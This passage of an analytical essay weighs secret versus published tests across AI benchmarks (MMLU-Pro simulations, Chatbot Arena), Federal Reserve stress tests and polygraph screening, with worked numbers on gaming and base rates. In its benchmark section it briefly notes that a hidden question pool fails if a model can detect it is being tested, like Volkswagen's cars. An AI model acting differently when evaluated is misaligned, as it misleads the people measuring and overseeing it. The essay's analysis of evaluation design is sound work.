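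Truong and colleagues illustrated this with the results of 48 AI models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark that then had 13,542 multiple-choice questions. They estimated which of eight underlying skills each question required, and took a pool of 400 questions. Their simulated evaluator knew about only four of the skills, and so had 90 usable questions. The simulated developer had a fixed capacity to divide among the eight skills. It neglected the four skills the evaluator didn't know about when the evaluator published its questions, however many there were. When the evaluator instead drew one question at random from a hidden set, a developer that knew about most of the skills and had enough sample tasks came close to the best possible result.

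Over 200 rounds without corrections, the developer's training drifted steadily further from what society needed, and more tasks per round sped up the drift. With corrections over the same number of rounds, the drift grew at first and then shrank. The worst combination was revealing many tasks and rarely updating the benchmark, which is how many public benchmarks operate.

The experiment used real questions and scores, but it simulated the developer with equations that always did what the theory predicted. It therefore shows that the theory is consistent with a realistic set of skills, but not that companies behave this way. Truong and colleagues also admit that finding and adding tasks is slow. HELM, a public collection of benchmarks from Stanford University, added only about 20 in five years. A hidden pool also gives no protection if a model can detect that it is being tested, as Volkswagen's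 cars did.

### Which parts of a benchmark to publish

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend keeping a benchmark's content private and making its design public. The content is the questions, answers and scoring rules. The design covers what the benchmark should measure and the evidence that it does so. Their main precedent is the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Its questions stay secret, but its publisher releases detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

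Supporters of full openness reply that any hidden part can conceal bias and favours people with inside access, and that evaluators should deal with leaks by continually adding new questions. Supporters of full secrecy think models can memorise so much that an evaluator should reveal nothing, even if outsiders then cannot repeat the test. There is evidence for both concerns. GPT-4, a model from 2023, solved ten out of ten old problems from a programming website and none of ten recent ones, which suggests that the old ones were in its training data. Scale AI runs private benchmarks and also sells training data to AI developers, so its customers' models may have been trained on similar tasks, and outsiders cannot check this without seeing the questions.

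Truong and colleagues think AI benchmarks need stricter secrecy than human exams, because people have limited memories and are unlikely to spread questions widely. The GRE leaks show that they are too optimistic about people. But they are right that testing a commercial AI model usually means sending every question to the company that runs it, which can store the questions.

They also want to keep scoring rules private. Chatbot Arena is a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its questions change constantly, but its ranking formula is known and fixed, so developers can train for what wins votes. Meta reportedly tried 27 versions of one model there and published only the best result. A secret scoring rule would be harder to justify for a minister, because she could not show that the tester had applied it wrongly. The random weights described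 earlier would give some of the same protection.

The most trusted of their examples is the face-recognition test run by NIST, which also ran the cipher competitions. NIST keeps the test images secret, publishes its procedures and detailed results, and has no product to sell. A government office that tested ministers would have a much greater stake in the results, so outsiders would need to inspect the hidden dilemmas, and each inspector could leak them.

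## Bank stress tests: from secret models to published ones

Truong and colleagues want the scoring rules of AI benchmarks to stay private. The US Federal Reserve long tested the country's largest banks similarly. Each year it announced the hypothetical recession it would use in the test, but withheld most details of how it would calculate the banks' losses. The banks complained that they could neither predict nor check the results, which determined how much money they had to hold in reserve. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to open the whole calculation to public comment, and in September 2026 it adopted final rules.

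### What the test measures and why a bad result is expensive

A bank's capital is, roughly, what it owns minus what it owes. Losses reduce capital first, so a bank with plenty of it can get through a recession and keep lending. The stress test estimates how much capital each bank would lose in a severe recession. The scenario specifies how 28 variables, including house prices and unemployment, change over time, and unemployment has to peak at 10 per cent or more. The Federal Reserve uses its own models to estimate each bank's losses and income under the scenario from detailed data about the bank's loans and investments.

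The main result of a stress test is a capital ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its assets and counts riskier assets more heavily. The Federal Reserve (2026) reported that the 32 banks in its 2026 test would together have lost nearly $708 billion. Their combined ratio would have fallen from 12.8 to 11.2 per cent before recovering, and every bank would have stayed above the legal minimum.

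Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who was at the Treasury during the first stress test, recounts the history of the tests in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025). In 2009, when the first test was run, investors did not know which banks were sound and assumed the worst. The test found that ten of the 19 largest banks needed a total of $75 billion more capital, and nine of them raised their share privately within six months. In later annual tests, the Federal Reserve could stop a bank that did badly from paying money out to its shareholders.

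Since 2020 the Federal Reserve has used the result to set each bank's stress capital buffer, which the bank is legally required to hold on top of the minimum. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) defines the buffer as the fall in the bank's capital ratio during the test plus a year of planned dividends, with a minimum of 2.5 per cent. For example, if a bank's ratio falls from 12 to 9 per cent in the test and its planned dividends equal 0.5 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, its buffer is 3.5 per cent. A bank that falls short faces limits on payouts and executive bonuses, as American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks* explains. Under a harsher model, a large bank may therefore have to hold billions of dollars more that it would rather lend or give to shareholders.

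The Federal Reserve had to publish the scenario by 15 February, but applied it to the banks' books as of 31 December. If a bank learned in February that the scenario included a collapse in house prices, it was too late to sell its mortgages. Brazil's auditors have the same advantage when they examine a mayor's past spending, because the mayor can no longer change it.

The models were the part of the stress tests that the Federal Reserve kept secret. Daniel Tarullo, then a Federal Reserve governor, said in 2016 that full disclosure would let banks take risks wherever the models measured them badly. In 2019 the Federal Reserve began to release more information, including some equations and the losses its models would predict on made-up loan portfolios (Federal Reserve 2019). It did not disclose the models in full. Some commenters had asked for more detail, while others had warned that banks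 could use it to reverse-engineer the test.

### From the lawsuit to the final rules

On 23 December 2024, the Federal Reserve announced that, for legal reasons, it would seek public comment on its stress test models and scenarios (*Due to evolving legal landscape & changes in the framework*, 2024). Associations representing large banks still sued that month, arguing that the testing process was opaque and that the Federal Reserve should have proposed its models and scenarios for public comment.

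American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and take public comments before they make it binding, a procedure called notice and comment. The legal case for publishing the stress test models this way became stronger in 2020, when the models started to determine each bank's capital requirement. Barr, who opposes publication, agrees that this case would disappear if the test no longer fed into the requirement.

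*Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (Aiken, Williams and colleagues, October 2025), a staff proposal, recommended publishing every model's equations, variables and coefficients, along with its known limitations and the alternatives that staff had considered. Each year the public could also comment on the scenario, for at least 30 days from about mid-October, and on any material change to the models. A change would be material if it could move any one bank's projected capital ratio by 0.2 percentage points, or all the banks' ratios by an average of 0.1 points.

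The new timetable would have let banks see the scenario before the end of the year, so the staff also proposed to test their books as of 30 September instead of 31 December. The banks would still learn the scenario too late to rearrange their books for it, although they would know the models all year.

In February 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) decided to keep the banks' existing buffers until 2027, when it could calculate new ones with models that took account of the comments. Barr voted against this (*Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, 2026). He had predicted that public comment would make the tests stagnate, and thought this was already happening because the banks would now hold capital based on out-of-date risks.

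The Federal Reserve adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one, with Barr again voting against them (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The rules differ little from the proposals, according to Bao (鲍) on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (*美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*). From 2028 each bank's buffer will depend on the average of its last two results. The Federal Reserve expects the changes to halve the year-to-year swings in requirements without materially changing their overall level. Banks with large trading businesses will face two sets of market shocks each year, and the set that produces the larger losses will count.

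### The case for publishing the models

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, defended the change mainly on due process grounds. regreport.info's *Fed opens stress tests to public comment* (2025) quotes her argument that regulated firms should have clear rules and that the public should be able to scrutinise how capital requirements are set. According to *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*, she acknowledged that the threat of a lawsuit had prompted the reform, but also pointed to lasting problems, including the lack of an appeals process.

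Aiken and colleagues expected practical benefits from publication too. Academics, analysts and banks could find mistakes in the models, and investors could better judge each bank's risks. A bank could work out how a new line of business would affect its buffer and plan its lending with fewer unpleasant surprises. Aiken and colleagues also conceded that banks might all come to rely on the same model of risk, and that the Federal Reserve might be slow to correct a model while banks built up risks that the model underestimated.

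The banking associations have a financial interest in this dispute, because lower requirements leave more money for lending and shareholders. Bao reports that large banks announced record payouts after the 2026 test. The associations' legal argument may still be right, but their interest affects how useful their comments will be. Barr expects banks to object to every part of a model that makes their requirements too high and to say nothing about the parts that make them too low. If the Federal Reserve corrected only the errors that banks pointed out, requirements would fall over time even if every correction were right.

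Park and Park's game leaves out a weakness in the case for openness. Every hat in the game is either good or bad, but a bank has reason to report flaws that hurt it and exploit flaws that favour it. For publication to expose the errors that favour banks, other readers must gain from finding them. Academics and rating agencies may find some, though they have far less at stake than the banks.

### Barr's warning about gaming

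In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), Barr predicted three kinds of gaming. A bank could compare the published models with its own to find and buy assets whose risk the Federal Reserve underestimates. It could make its books look safer on the snapshot date. Or it could buy short-term insurance that works in the test but would be too expensive to maintain in a real crisis.

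In the late 2010s, some banks bought "macro hedges", contracts that paid out in a recession much like the one in the stress test. Investors thought such a recession very unlikely, so the contracts were cheap, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. But the contracts were short-term and would have become too expensive to renew once a real recession began. Supervisors eventually stopped the practice.

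The macro hedges are the best evidence that banks adjust to the test, but they support a narrower conclusion than Barr draws. Banks made this adjustment while most details of the models were secret, because they only needed to know that the scenario would be a deep recession. Model secrecy did not prevent gaming, and careful supervision caught at least some of it. Full publication would probably make gaming more precise, because a bank could search for loans for which a model's estimates are wrong. The size of this effect is unknown, and Barr complained that the proposal admitted gaming would increase but did not try to estimate by how much.

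Barr also thinks that models needing public comment before any material change could become formulaic. That happened to the stress tests regulators ran on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two huge mortgage companies, before the financial crisis, and the tests missed the growing danger. He worries that banks will neglect their own analysis of risk and crowd into assets for which the published models project low losses, so that one error in a model affects the whole banking system.

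Barr also argued that the Federal Reserve was weakening the models as it published them. Its changes to three groups of models would have raised the banks' projected capital in the 2024 or 2025 tests by about $115 billion. The staff expected a revised income model to offset most of this increase, but Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the new model would use figures from the banks. Changing the models while publishing them makes it hard to identify the effect of publication. If requirements fall, the cause could be gaming, one-sided comments or more generous models.

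The 2026 results have the same problem. Campbell (2026) reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that the banks' total capital fell by less than in any test since 2020. The banks had seen the proposed scenario in October 2025, more than two months before the end-of-year snapshot. But Barr had already described that scenario as mild by past standards, and the banks had less reason than usual to prepare because the Federal Reserve was about to freeze their buffers.

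Barr compared full transparency to handing out exam questions in advance. The models are closer to a marking scheme, which, unlike the questions, shows a bank which wrong answers will earn full marks. His point that publication is hard to reverse was stronger. If the comments had shown that publishing was a mistake, the Federal Reserve would have had to replace the models, because the banks would already have seen them. A government unsure whether to publish the scoring of a value test would have the same reason to publish it in stages.

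### When secrecy makes a bank too cautious

Under secrecy, a bank may refuse to make a good loan because it does not know how the regulator will judge it, a drawback that Barr says less about. In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, Leitner and Williams (2020) use a model with one bank and one regulator to weigh this drawback against the risk of gaming.

The bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. It knows exactly what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis, while the regulator has only an imperfect estimate from its stress-test model. The bank always prefers the risky asset because other people would bear part of any damage. The regulator wants the bank to choose it only if the asset would be worth enough in a crisis.

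A bank that chooses the safe asset always passes the test, but one that chooses the risky asset passes only if the regulator's estimate is above a pass mark the bank knows in advance. If it fails, it has to replace the risky asset with the safe one and also bears a cost, such as a fall in its share price. The regulator decides whether to tell the bank its estimate before the bank chooses.

If the regulator reveals a passing estimate, the bank takes the risky asset even when it knows that the estimate is far too high. Leitner and Williams call this gaming. If the regulator keeps the estimate secret, the bank has to judge its chances of passing from what it knows about the asset. A bad asset is more likely to fail the test, so the bank may avoid it. But the bank may also avoid a fairly good asset, because the regulator's model could undervalue it.

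This example uses invented numbers, with payoffs in the same form as Leitner and Williams's first example. A safe loan pays back $100 whatever happens. A risky loan pays back $200 in normal times and less than $100 in a crisis, which has a 20 per cent chance. If there is a crisis and the bank has made the risky loan, the rest of society loses $350. There are three equally common kinds of risky loan.

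| Kind of loan | Value in a crisis | Average gain to the bank | Average gain to society | Passes a strict test | Passes a lenient test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | $20 | $64 | −$6 | 20% | 40% |
| Middling | $70 | $74 | $4 | 50% | 80% |
| Strong | $90 | $78 | $8 | 90% | 98% |

The gains are relative to the safe loan, and society's gain includes the bank's. The bank would like to make all three kinds of loan, but society is better off without the weak ones.

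Suppose failing the test costs the bank $100. Under a strict secret test, a middling loan gives the bank an even chance of gaining $74 or losing $100, so it makes the safe loan instead. This is too cautious, because society would have gained from the middling loan. Under a lenient secret test, the middling loan gives the bank an 80 per cent chance of gaining $74 and a 20 per cent chance of losing $100, so the bank makes it. The bank still avoids weak loans, because a 40 per cent chance of gaining $64 does not make up for a 60 per cent chance of losing $100.

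| Test | Risky loans the bank attempts | Society's average gain per opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, estimate revealed | Any that will pass | $2.67 |
| Strict, estimate secret | Strong | $2.40 |
| Lenient, estimate revealed | Any that will pass | $2.88 |
| Lenient, estimate secret | Middling and strong | $3.68 |

If the regulator could use only the strict test, it would do better to reveal its estimate. But Leitner and Williams prove that, in their model, full secrecy is better than full disclosure whenever the regulator is free to set the pass mark. Secrecy prevents gaming, and an easier test deals with the over-caution.

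### When a hint works better than silence

However, full secrecy is not always best. Suppose failing the test costs the bank only $25. The lenient secret test no longer deters weak loans, because the bank's expected gain of $25.60 exceeds its expected loss of $15. The strict secret test does deter them, and society gains $3.07 on average, but half of the middling loans now fail.

A regulator can do better by keeping the lenient pass mark and telling the bank beforehand whether the regulator's estimate would be high enough to pass the strict test as well. If so, the bank is certain to pass and makes the loan whatever its quality. If not, a weak loan has only a 25 per cent chance of passing. Its expected gain is then $16 and its expected loss $18.75, so the bank turns it down but still attempts middling and strong loans. Society's average gain rises to $3.28, although some weak loans get through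 when the estimate is high.

The illustration has only two pass marks, but the regulator in Leitner and Williams's model can set any pass mark. Leitner and Williams find that a secret, easy test is best for a bank with little appetite for the risky asset, and a hard test with partial disclosure is best for a bank with a strong appetite. In some cases, the regulator can do even better by sending the same message for very low and very high estimates, though a bank would be hard to persuade that such a message was helpful.

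These policies require the regulator to keep its promises. A regulator that might change what it discloses after seeing the estimate cannot credibly give hints, so it may have to choose between revealing everything and revealing nothing. The regulator also needs a pass mark that suits the bank. In the illustration, the lenient secret test works on a bank that loses $100 by failing but not on one that loses $25. Leitner and Williams show that if banks differ enough and the regulator must apply the same pass mark to all of them, full disclosure is better than full secrecy. This exception is important because the Federal Reserve applies the same models to 32 banks with very different businesses.

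Leitner and Williams suggest that the same reasoning applies to a board of directors approving a manager's plan, or an investor deciding whether to accept a financial adviser's recommendation. In each case, someone with useful knowledge can also reject a proposal. One name for this problem is the gatekeeping expert's dilemma. If such experts explain exactly what they will accept, people can write bad proposals that meet the criteria. If they explain nothing, their knowledge cannot improve any proposals, and cautious people may withhold good ones. A deliberately vague answer can be a sensible compromise, because it steers people away from the worst proposals without telling them how little they need to do to pass.

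### How well the model fits the banks

There is some evidence that uncertainty makes banks cautious. Leitner and Williams cite a 2016 study by Gissler, Oldfather and Ruffino, which suggests that banks made fewer mortgage loans while they were unsure what the rules for a certain type of mortgage would be. The study concerns a regulation that was still being written, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't measure the effect of secret stress-test models. Barr's history includes a more direct example from the system before 2020, when large banks complained that unpredictability led them to hold more capital and plan lower payouts than they otherwise would have.

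Barr thinks much of this caution is good. Banks keep a cushion above their required capital partly because they cannot be sure of next year's result, and he expects the cushion to shrink once the test becomes predictable. A bank's shareholders see the cushion as idle money, while supervisors see it as protection against a crisis that the test scenarios did not include. Leitner and Williams's distinction between good and bad risks does not settle this disagreement, because the answer depends on what the banks would have done with the money.

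Their model also leaves out the main practical benefit that the Federal Reserve's staff hoped for from publication, which was that outsiders would find mistakes and improve the regulator's estimates. The model takes the accuracy of those estimates as given. It also covers a single test, whereas real banks are tested every year or two and can learn about a secret model from each result. Both omissions make secrecy look better than it may be in practice. Another difference is that since 2020 a bad result has usually meant a larger buffer instead of outright failure, so a small error in the regulator's models does less harm to a bank near the passing threshold.

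Barr's proposal would change the consequences of the test and keep its methods private. He wants the Federal Reserve to set capital buffers by ordinary published regulation, raise those requirements to make up the difference, and use stress tests to look for problems. Supervisors could then run several scenarios and change the models quickly. Banks would have much less to gain from gaming the test and less to fear from an unexpected result. But requirements would fit each bank's risks less closely, although Barr would let the Federal Reserve impose individual ones in exceptional cases. According to Bao, Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the campaign group Better Markets, has taken a similar view.

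A government could treat a value test the same way, using a bad result only as a reason to look more closely. Otherwise the honest finance minister might respond to secret scoring much as a bank does, and keep her original views even when new evidence about pensions should change them. A published statement that moderate changes are normal and only large ones lead to an inquiry would reduce that pressure without revealing how the tester scores each dilemma.

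This lenient version of secrecy would work less well for a value test than for a bank. In Leitner and Williams's model, the same bank is tempted to game the test and afraid of failing it, so an easier test can encourage good loans while the fear of failure still discourages bad ones. In a value test, the honest minister is afraid of failing, but it is the manipulator who is tempted to game the test. An easier test helps the minister, but it also gives the manipulator more room to manipulate, and a foreign government may lose very little if she fails. In the illustration, a bank that lost nothing by failing would attempt every weak loan, however strict the secret test.

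## Polygraph screening: a weak test protected by belief in it

A government that screens officials for disloyalty must choose between a lenient test, which lets spies through, and a strict one, which accuses loyal people. American security agencies have faced this choice for decades with the polygraph, or lie detector. It is the nearest thing in regular use to a value test, but it is meant to detect lies, not changed values. At best it could catch a minister who was knowingly hiding a new loyalty, but not one who answered sincerely.

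An examiner interviews the test-taker, then asks a series of questions while sensors record breathing, heart rate and blood pressure. The examiner studies the charts and judges whether the person was lying. No known bodily response occurs only when people lie, so a loyal employee who is afraid that nobody will believe her can produce much the same chart as a spy who is afraid of being caught.

Police mostly use the polygraph to ask about a known event, with questions such as "Did you take the file home yesterday?" The suspect and the examiner both know what would make the answer true. A screening interview has no known event, so the examiner has to ask something like "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" An employee who once complained to her husband about a delayed project may not know whether that counts. Two people who have committed the same small indiscretion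 can interpret the question differently and have different physical reactions.

### The National Academies review

The law required the US Department of Energy to polygraph staff at its nuclear laboratories, and in the early 2000s the department asked for a scientific review of the test. A committee of the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academies, wrote the review, *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003).

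The committee used 57 studies to estimate the polygraph's accuracy. All of them concerned specific incidents, usually mock crimes in which volunteers had little to lose, and only four added general questions like those screeners ask. Just one field study dealt directly with screening job applicants, and it was flawed. Most of the relevant research was of lower quality than American science agencies normally require to fund a study.

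The committee concluded that a polygraph test about a specific incident can tell lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection", if the people tested haven't been trained to beat it. It expected screening to be less accurate. It also thought the published accuracy figures were too high even for specific incidents, because laboratory tests are more uniform than real ones and the examiner in many field studies already knew the evidence against the suspect. Some truthful people may also be at a disadvantage, as there is evidence that members of stigmatised groups and people whom others already believe to be guilty can react as liars are expected to. This could affect a minister whose colleagues had begun to suspect her.

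The committee also worried about countermeasures, or deliberate attempts to beat the test. People can consciously alter everything the polygraph measures, and the committee thought effective methods could probably be learned. Spies have the strongest reasons to learn them and the most help. Nobody had established how well examiners could detect countermeasures. The National Research Council asked federal agencies for any classified research on the subject, and a classified briefing revealed none. The agencies were not collecting their own results in a form that would show how accurate their screening was. Outsiders could not tell whether the agencies were hiding what they knew about the test's weaknesses or had never studied them.

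The psychologists William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar revisited the review in 2019 and judged that the quality of the research had changed little since it was published and that the review's main conclusions still stood. Brian O'Neill, who spent 27 years at the CIA, calls recent tests at the Pentagon "more theater than fact" in *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers* (2026).

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

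Even a much better polygraph would be poor at screening, because spies are so rare. The committee illustrated this with an imaginary workforce of 10,000 that includes ten spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. At 0.90, a random spy's chart would look more deceptive than a random loyal employee's chart nine times out of ten. The committee thought real screening could not be that accurate.

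Examiners still have to decide how suspicious a chart must look before the person fails. The committee calculated results for a strict threshold that catches most spies and a lenient one that spares most loyal employees.

| | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 8,392 |
| Lenient threshold | 2 | 39 | 8 | 9,951 |

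The strict test catches 80 per cent of the spies, which is eight of the ten, and wrongly fails 16 per cent of the other 9,990 employees, which is nearly 1,600 people. About one in 200 of the 1,606 employees who fail is a spy. The lenient test fails only 41 people, including two spies, and passes the other eight.

The calculation works for any test. If *p* is the base rate (the share of the tested population that is guilty), *s* the share of guilty people who fail and *f* the share of innocent people who fail, then the chance that somebody who fails is guilty is

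*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

For the strict test, *p* is 0.001, *s* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.16, so the probability that someone who fails is a spy is 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.1598), or 0.5 per cent. For that probability to reach 50 per cent, the test would have to fail no more than eight loyal employees instead of 1,598, without missing any more spies.

The same test looks far better in a criminal investigation. If half of 10,000 suspects are guilty, 4,000 guilty people and about 800 innocent ones fail at the strict threshold, so 83 per cent of those who fail are guilty. The National Research Council found that, across the range it examined, the base rate affected the ratio of false alarms to correct ones more than either the test's accuracy or the choice of threshold did. It warned that people who had seen the polygraph work in criminal cases should not assume it would work for screening.

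Doctors also screen healthy people for rare diseases with imperfect tests, but they usually have a more accurate test for those who test positive. The polygraph has no such follow-up. Repeating it would help somewhat if its errors were pure chance, since requiring two failures would catch about six of the ten spies and wrongly fail about 256 loyal employees. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because an employee who was anxious the first time will probably be anxious again. The committee therefore advised agencies that insisted on screening to treat a failure only as a reason to investigate, never as grounds for dismissal. At the strict threshold, this would still mean about 200 investigations for every spy found.

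Without enough investigators, polygraph cases can go unresolved. An official commission on FBI security, whose findings the National Research Council discusses, reported that the CIA at one point had several hundred such cases. The officers concerned were in effect suspended, some for years, and morale suffered badly.

Nobody knows the base rate of manipulated values among ministers. If one minister in 20 had manipulated values and a value test had the error rates of the strict polygraph, about one in five of those who failed would actually have manipulated values. If all the ministers had relied on the same slanted adviser and it had changed the values of half of them, five in six of those who failed would. A tester therefore needs independent evidence of how common manipulation is, such as from inspecting the adviser, to judge how likely it is that a minister who fails has manipulated values.

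### What hiding the method can and cannot do

Secrecy can stop guilty people from preparing, which keeps *s* from falling. But it doesn't reduce *f*, because loyal employees fail when they are nervous or misunderstand a question. Even if the agency kept its method so secret that all ten spies failed at the strict threshold, they would be ten among the 1,608 people who failed. That is about one in 160, which is hardly better than before.

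Secrecy could even cause more false alarms, because an employee who does not know what an examiner means by "unauthorized person" has more reason to worry about her answer. The agency could reduce this confusion by explaining its questions in advance, although the committee thought instructions would not eliminate it.

Secrecy is useful in one kind of polygraph test, the concealed information test, in which the examiner asks about details that only a guilty person would recognise. The National Research Council gives the example of prisoners captured in Afghanistan in 2001. Someone who had been to an al-Qaeda training camp would know what it looked like, while an innocent prisoner would not, so a reaction to the correct description would suggest that the prisoner had been there. The agency can publish how such a test works as long as it keeps the details secret, much as a cipher's user protects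 only the key.

This works only if the examiner already knows specific details about what the guilty person did. A screener looking for unknown spies has none. Someone testing the finance minister might have a few, if investigators had found a secret meeting or a message from the bank, but those details would be useful only if she knew about them too. If an adviser had steered her through ordinary conversation, she would have no guilty knowledge to recognise.

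### Deterrence through belief

Defenders of polygraph screening can accept all of this and still argue that it discourages spying and makes people confess. The committee thought this was likely to be partly true. It also distinguished the test's usefulness from its accuracy, since any procedure people believe in will deter them, whether or not it works. It found no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a real polygraph than with a dummy machine they think is real.

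This deterrence differs from that on Belgian motorways, where drivers could know the true odds and still slow down. Suppose an official is certain to face a polygraph, and would gain 1 from selling a document but lose 4 if she were caught. If she believes the polygraph catches 80 per cent of spies, she expects to lose 3.2 and doesn't sell. If she learns that it uses the lenient threshold and catches only 20 per cent, her expected loss falls to 0.8 and selling becomes worthwhile. An agency that published its true detection rate would therefore lose some of the benefit of testing.

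The committee acknowledged this problem. It thought the deterrent would be stronger if employees were unsure how suspicious a chart had to look to fail, and much weaker if they knew that nobody ever failed. There were already signs that very few failed. The Defense Department reported in 2001 that 290 of 8,784 counterintelligence polygraphs, about 3 per cent, had produced a significant response or useful information. The FBI tested about 700 of its staff after the arrest of Robert Hanssen, an agent who had spied for Moscow, and its director said in 2002 that fewer than 1 per cent had results that remained unresolved. Such low rates suggest lenient thresholds, which miss most spies.

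Security by obscurity usually means hiding how a system works. An agency that relies on belief in the polygraph must also hide how badly the test works, which is harder because independent scientists can find that out and publish it. The National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002) suggested that much of the polygraph's usefulness might come from its "mystique", and that the offenders who confess are those unaware of its weaknesses. A foreign intelligence service can read the same review and tell its agents. Belief in the test is therefore more likely to deter amateurs and people tempted on impulse than the professional spies who do the most damage. The Academies' committee found hardly any research on what makes screening deter people, so the size of the effect on either group is unknown.

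### The danger of believing a pass

An agency that promotes belief in its test may come to believe in it too. The National Research Council worried more about this than about the loss of deterrence. Its members had talked to polygraph and counterintelligence officials in several agencies and found a widespread belief that anyone who passed was cleared of suspicion.

In the imaginary workforce, passing the test is only weak evidence that an employee is not a spy. One employee in 1,000 is a spy before any test, compared with about one in 1,245 among those who pass at the lenient threshold. An agency that relaxed its other precautions because of such a result would be less safe than if it had never tested anybody. The committee thought that if Hanssen had taken three screening tests during 15 years of spying, he would probably have escaped detection until he had done considerable damage, even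 without trying to beat the polygraph. If each test had the lenient threshold's 20 per cent chance of catching a spy, and the results were independent, he would have had about an even chance of passing all three.

An agency probably cannot keep the deterrent without also creating false confidence in the test, because the security officials who decide how far to trust a polygraph result may have to take the test themselves. If the agency tells them that the test misses most spies, some of the people it hopes to deter will know, but if it tells them that the test works, they will rely on it too much.

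A government that exaggerated the power of a value test would run the same risk. Colleagues would trust a minister more after she passed, so a manipulator who had helped her pass would benefit from her greater influence.

The committee recommended that the government fund a search for better methods and have an organisation with no stake in any technique run much of the research, with outside review and open publication wherever possible. It wanted agencies to keep research secret only to protect identifiable matters of national security. For a value test, this would mean publishing the error rates even if the government kept the test items hidden. Losing deterrence would be a real drawback, but people deciding a minister's future would know how far they could trust the result.

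### Protecting the test by law

American prosecutors have also tried to protect the polygraph by charging people who taught others to pass it. Chad Dixon, a polygraph coach from Indiana, received eight months in prison in 2013. Doug Williams, a former police polygraph examiner from Oklahoma, received two years in 2015. Both had coached undercover agents who said they wanted to lie to the federal government. The charges were for obstruction and fraud, since publishing criticism of the polygraph or information about it is not in itself a crime in the United States.

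Such prosecutions probably make it harder for ordinary job applicants to buy coaching, but a foreign intelligence service can train its agents at home. The prosecutions may also discourage researchers from coaching volunteers to look for flaws in a test, so a law against coaching people for a value test would need a clear exemption for this research.

### From disloyalty to dissent

The choice of questions can be a problem as well as the polygraph's accuracy. In July 2025 the New York Times reported that the FBI had greatly increased its use of polygraphs under its new director, Kash Patel. Techdirt's *Kash Patel’s ‘Leadership’ Is Pretty Much Just Libel Lawsuits And Lie Detectors* (2026), a hostile commentary, quotes the report at length. The bureau had reportedly asked senior employees, in interviews and polygraph tests, whether they had said anything negative about Patel. In another case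 it used the polygraph to find out who had told journalists that he had asked for a service weapon, an unusual request because he is not an agent. Dozens of officials had to take a test, but it was unclear how many were asked about Patel himself.

By May 2026, the broadcaster MS NOW had reported that Patel ordered polygraphs for more than two dozen current and former members of his security detail and other staff. The FBI's spokesman disputed the same report's claim that Patel had been missing meetings, but did not address the polygraphs. Techdirt took this silence as a sign that the story was true. The silence is weak evidence, since officials often refuse to discuss internal inquiries. All these accounts also rest on unnamed sources.

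At the Pentagon, the dispute concerned a much larger programme. In October 2025 the Washington Post obtained two draft memos by Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, and its story also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). One memo would have required all staff of the defense secretary's office and the Joint Staff, more than 5,000 people, to sign agreements not to release non-public information without permission. The other would have introduced random polygraphs at headquarters. According to GreaterGood's *Generals Face Random Polygraphs As Pentagon Secrecy Rules Tighten*, the memos set no limit on the number of tests, and even the highest-ranking generals could have been selected. A Pentagon spokesperson called the press accounts inaccurate.

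It is unclear whether Feinberg ever signed the memos. The polygraphs the Pentagon reportedly carried out the following August were part of a leak inquiry, not a random programme. Newspapers had reported that the United States was rationing missile interceptors because of the war with Iran, a claim the administration strongly denied. Investigators then tested about 50 Joint Staff members, including officers and civilians. *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* (Loving, 2026) reports that investigators asked them whether they had given journalists unauthorised information. The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, would not discuss personnel or investigations, but said the Pentagon took all leaks of classified information extremely seriously. *Top US military officials face lie-detectors in hunt over leaked munitions data* (The New Indian Express, 2026) notes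 that polygraphs are routine for staff with access to the most sensitive secrets, but that analysts and officials called their use on this scale in a leak inquiry rare or even unprecedented.

In November 2026 the Justice Department threatened some of its political appointees with polygraph tests. *Trump DOJ's Paranoid Leak Hunt Turns on Its Own Loyalists* (McHardy, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Jordan Fox, the attorney general's chief of staff, told them there was a leaker among them and gave them 48 hours to confess, after which they could be tested. A spokeswoman defended the warning, saying leaks about investigations could endanger national security and public safety. A threat like this can produce a confession before anyone is tested, so its effect depends on what the appointees believe about the polygraph.

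The officials reasonably argue that governments must protect secrets, and a leak inquiry is a better use of the polygraph than general screening because the base rate is higher. If one of the 50 Joint Staff members was the leaker, the base rate was one in 50 instead of one in 1,000. But with the error rates of the strict test, about eight innocent people would fail, and the leaker usually would too. A superior who wanted to get rid of a critic could then pick one of the eight and cite the test result as the reason. None of the reports shows that this happened, but it is a risk with any test that produces many false alarms when the people in charge decide what happens to those who fail.

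The reported questions about Patel show more directly how screening for loyalty can turn into screening for dissent. An agency starts by asking about espionage, which is a crime, then about leaks, some of which are crimes, and then about criticism of its director, which can be an ordinary disagreement at work. Each step can seem to follow from the last. Because the interviews are confidential, the public learns what examiners ask only when someone leaks it, and the leaker then becomes a target of the next round of tests.

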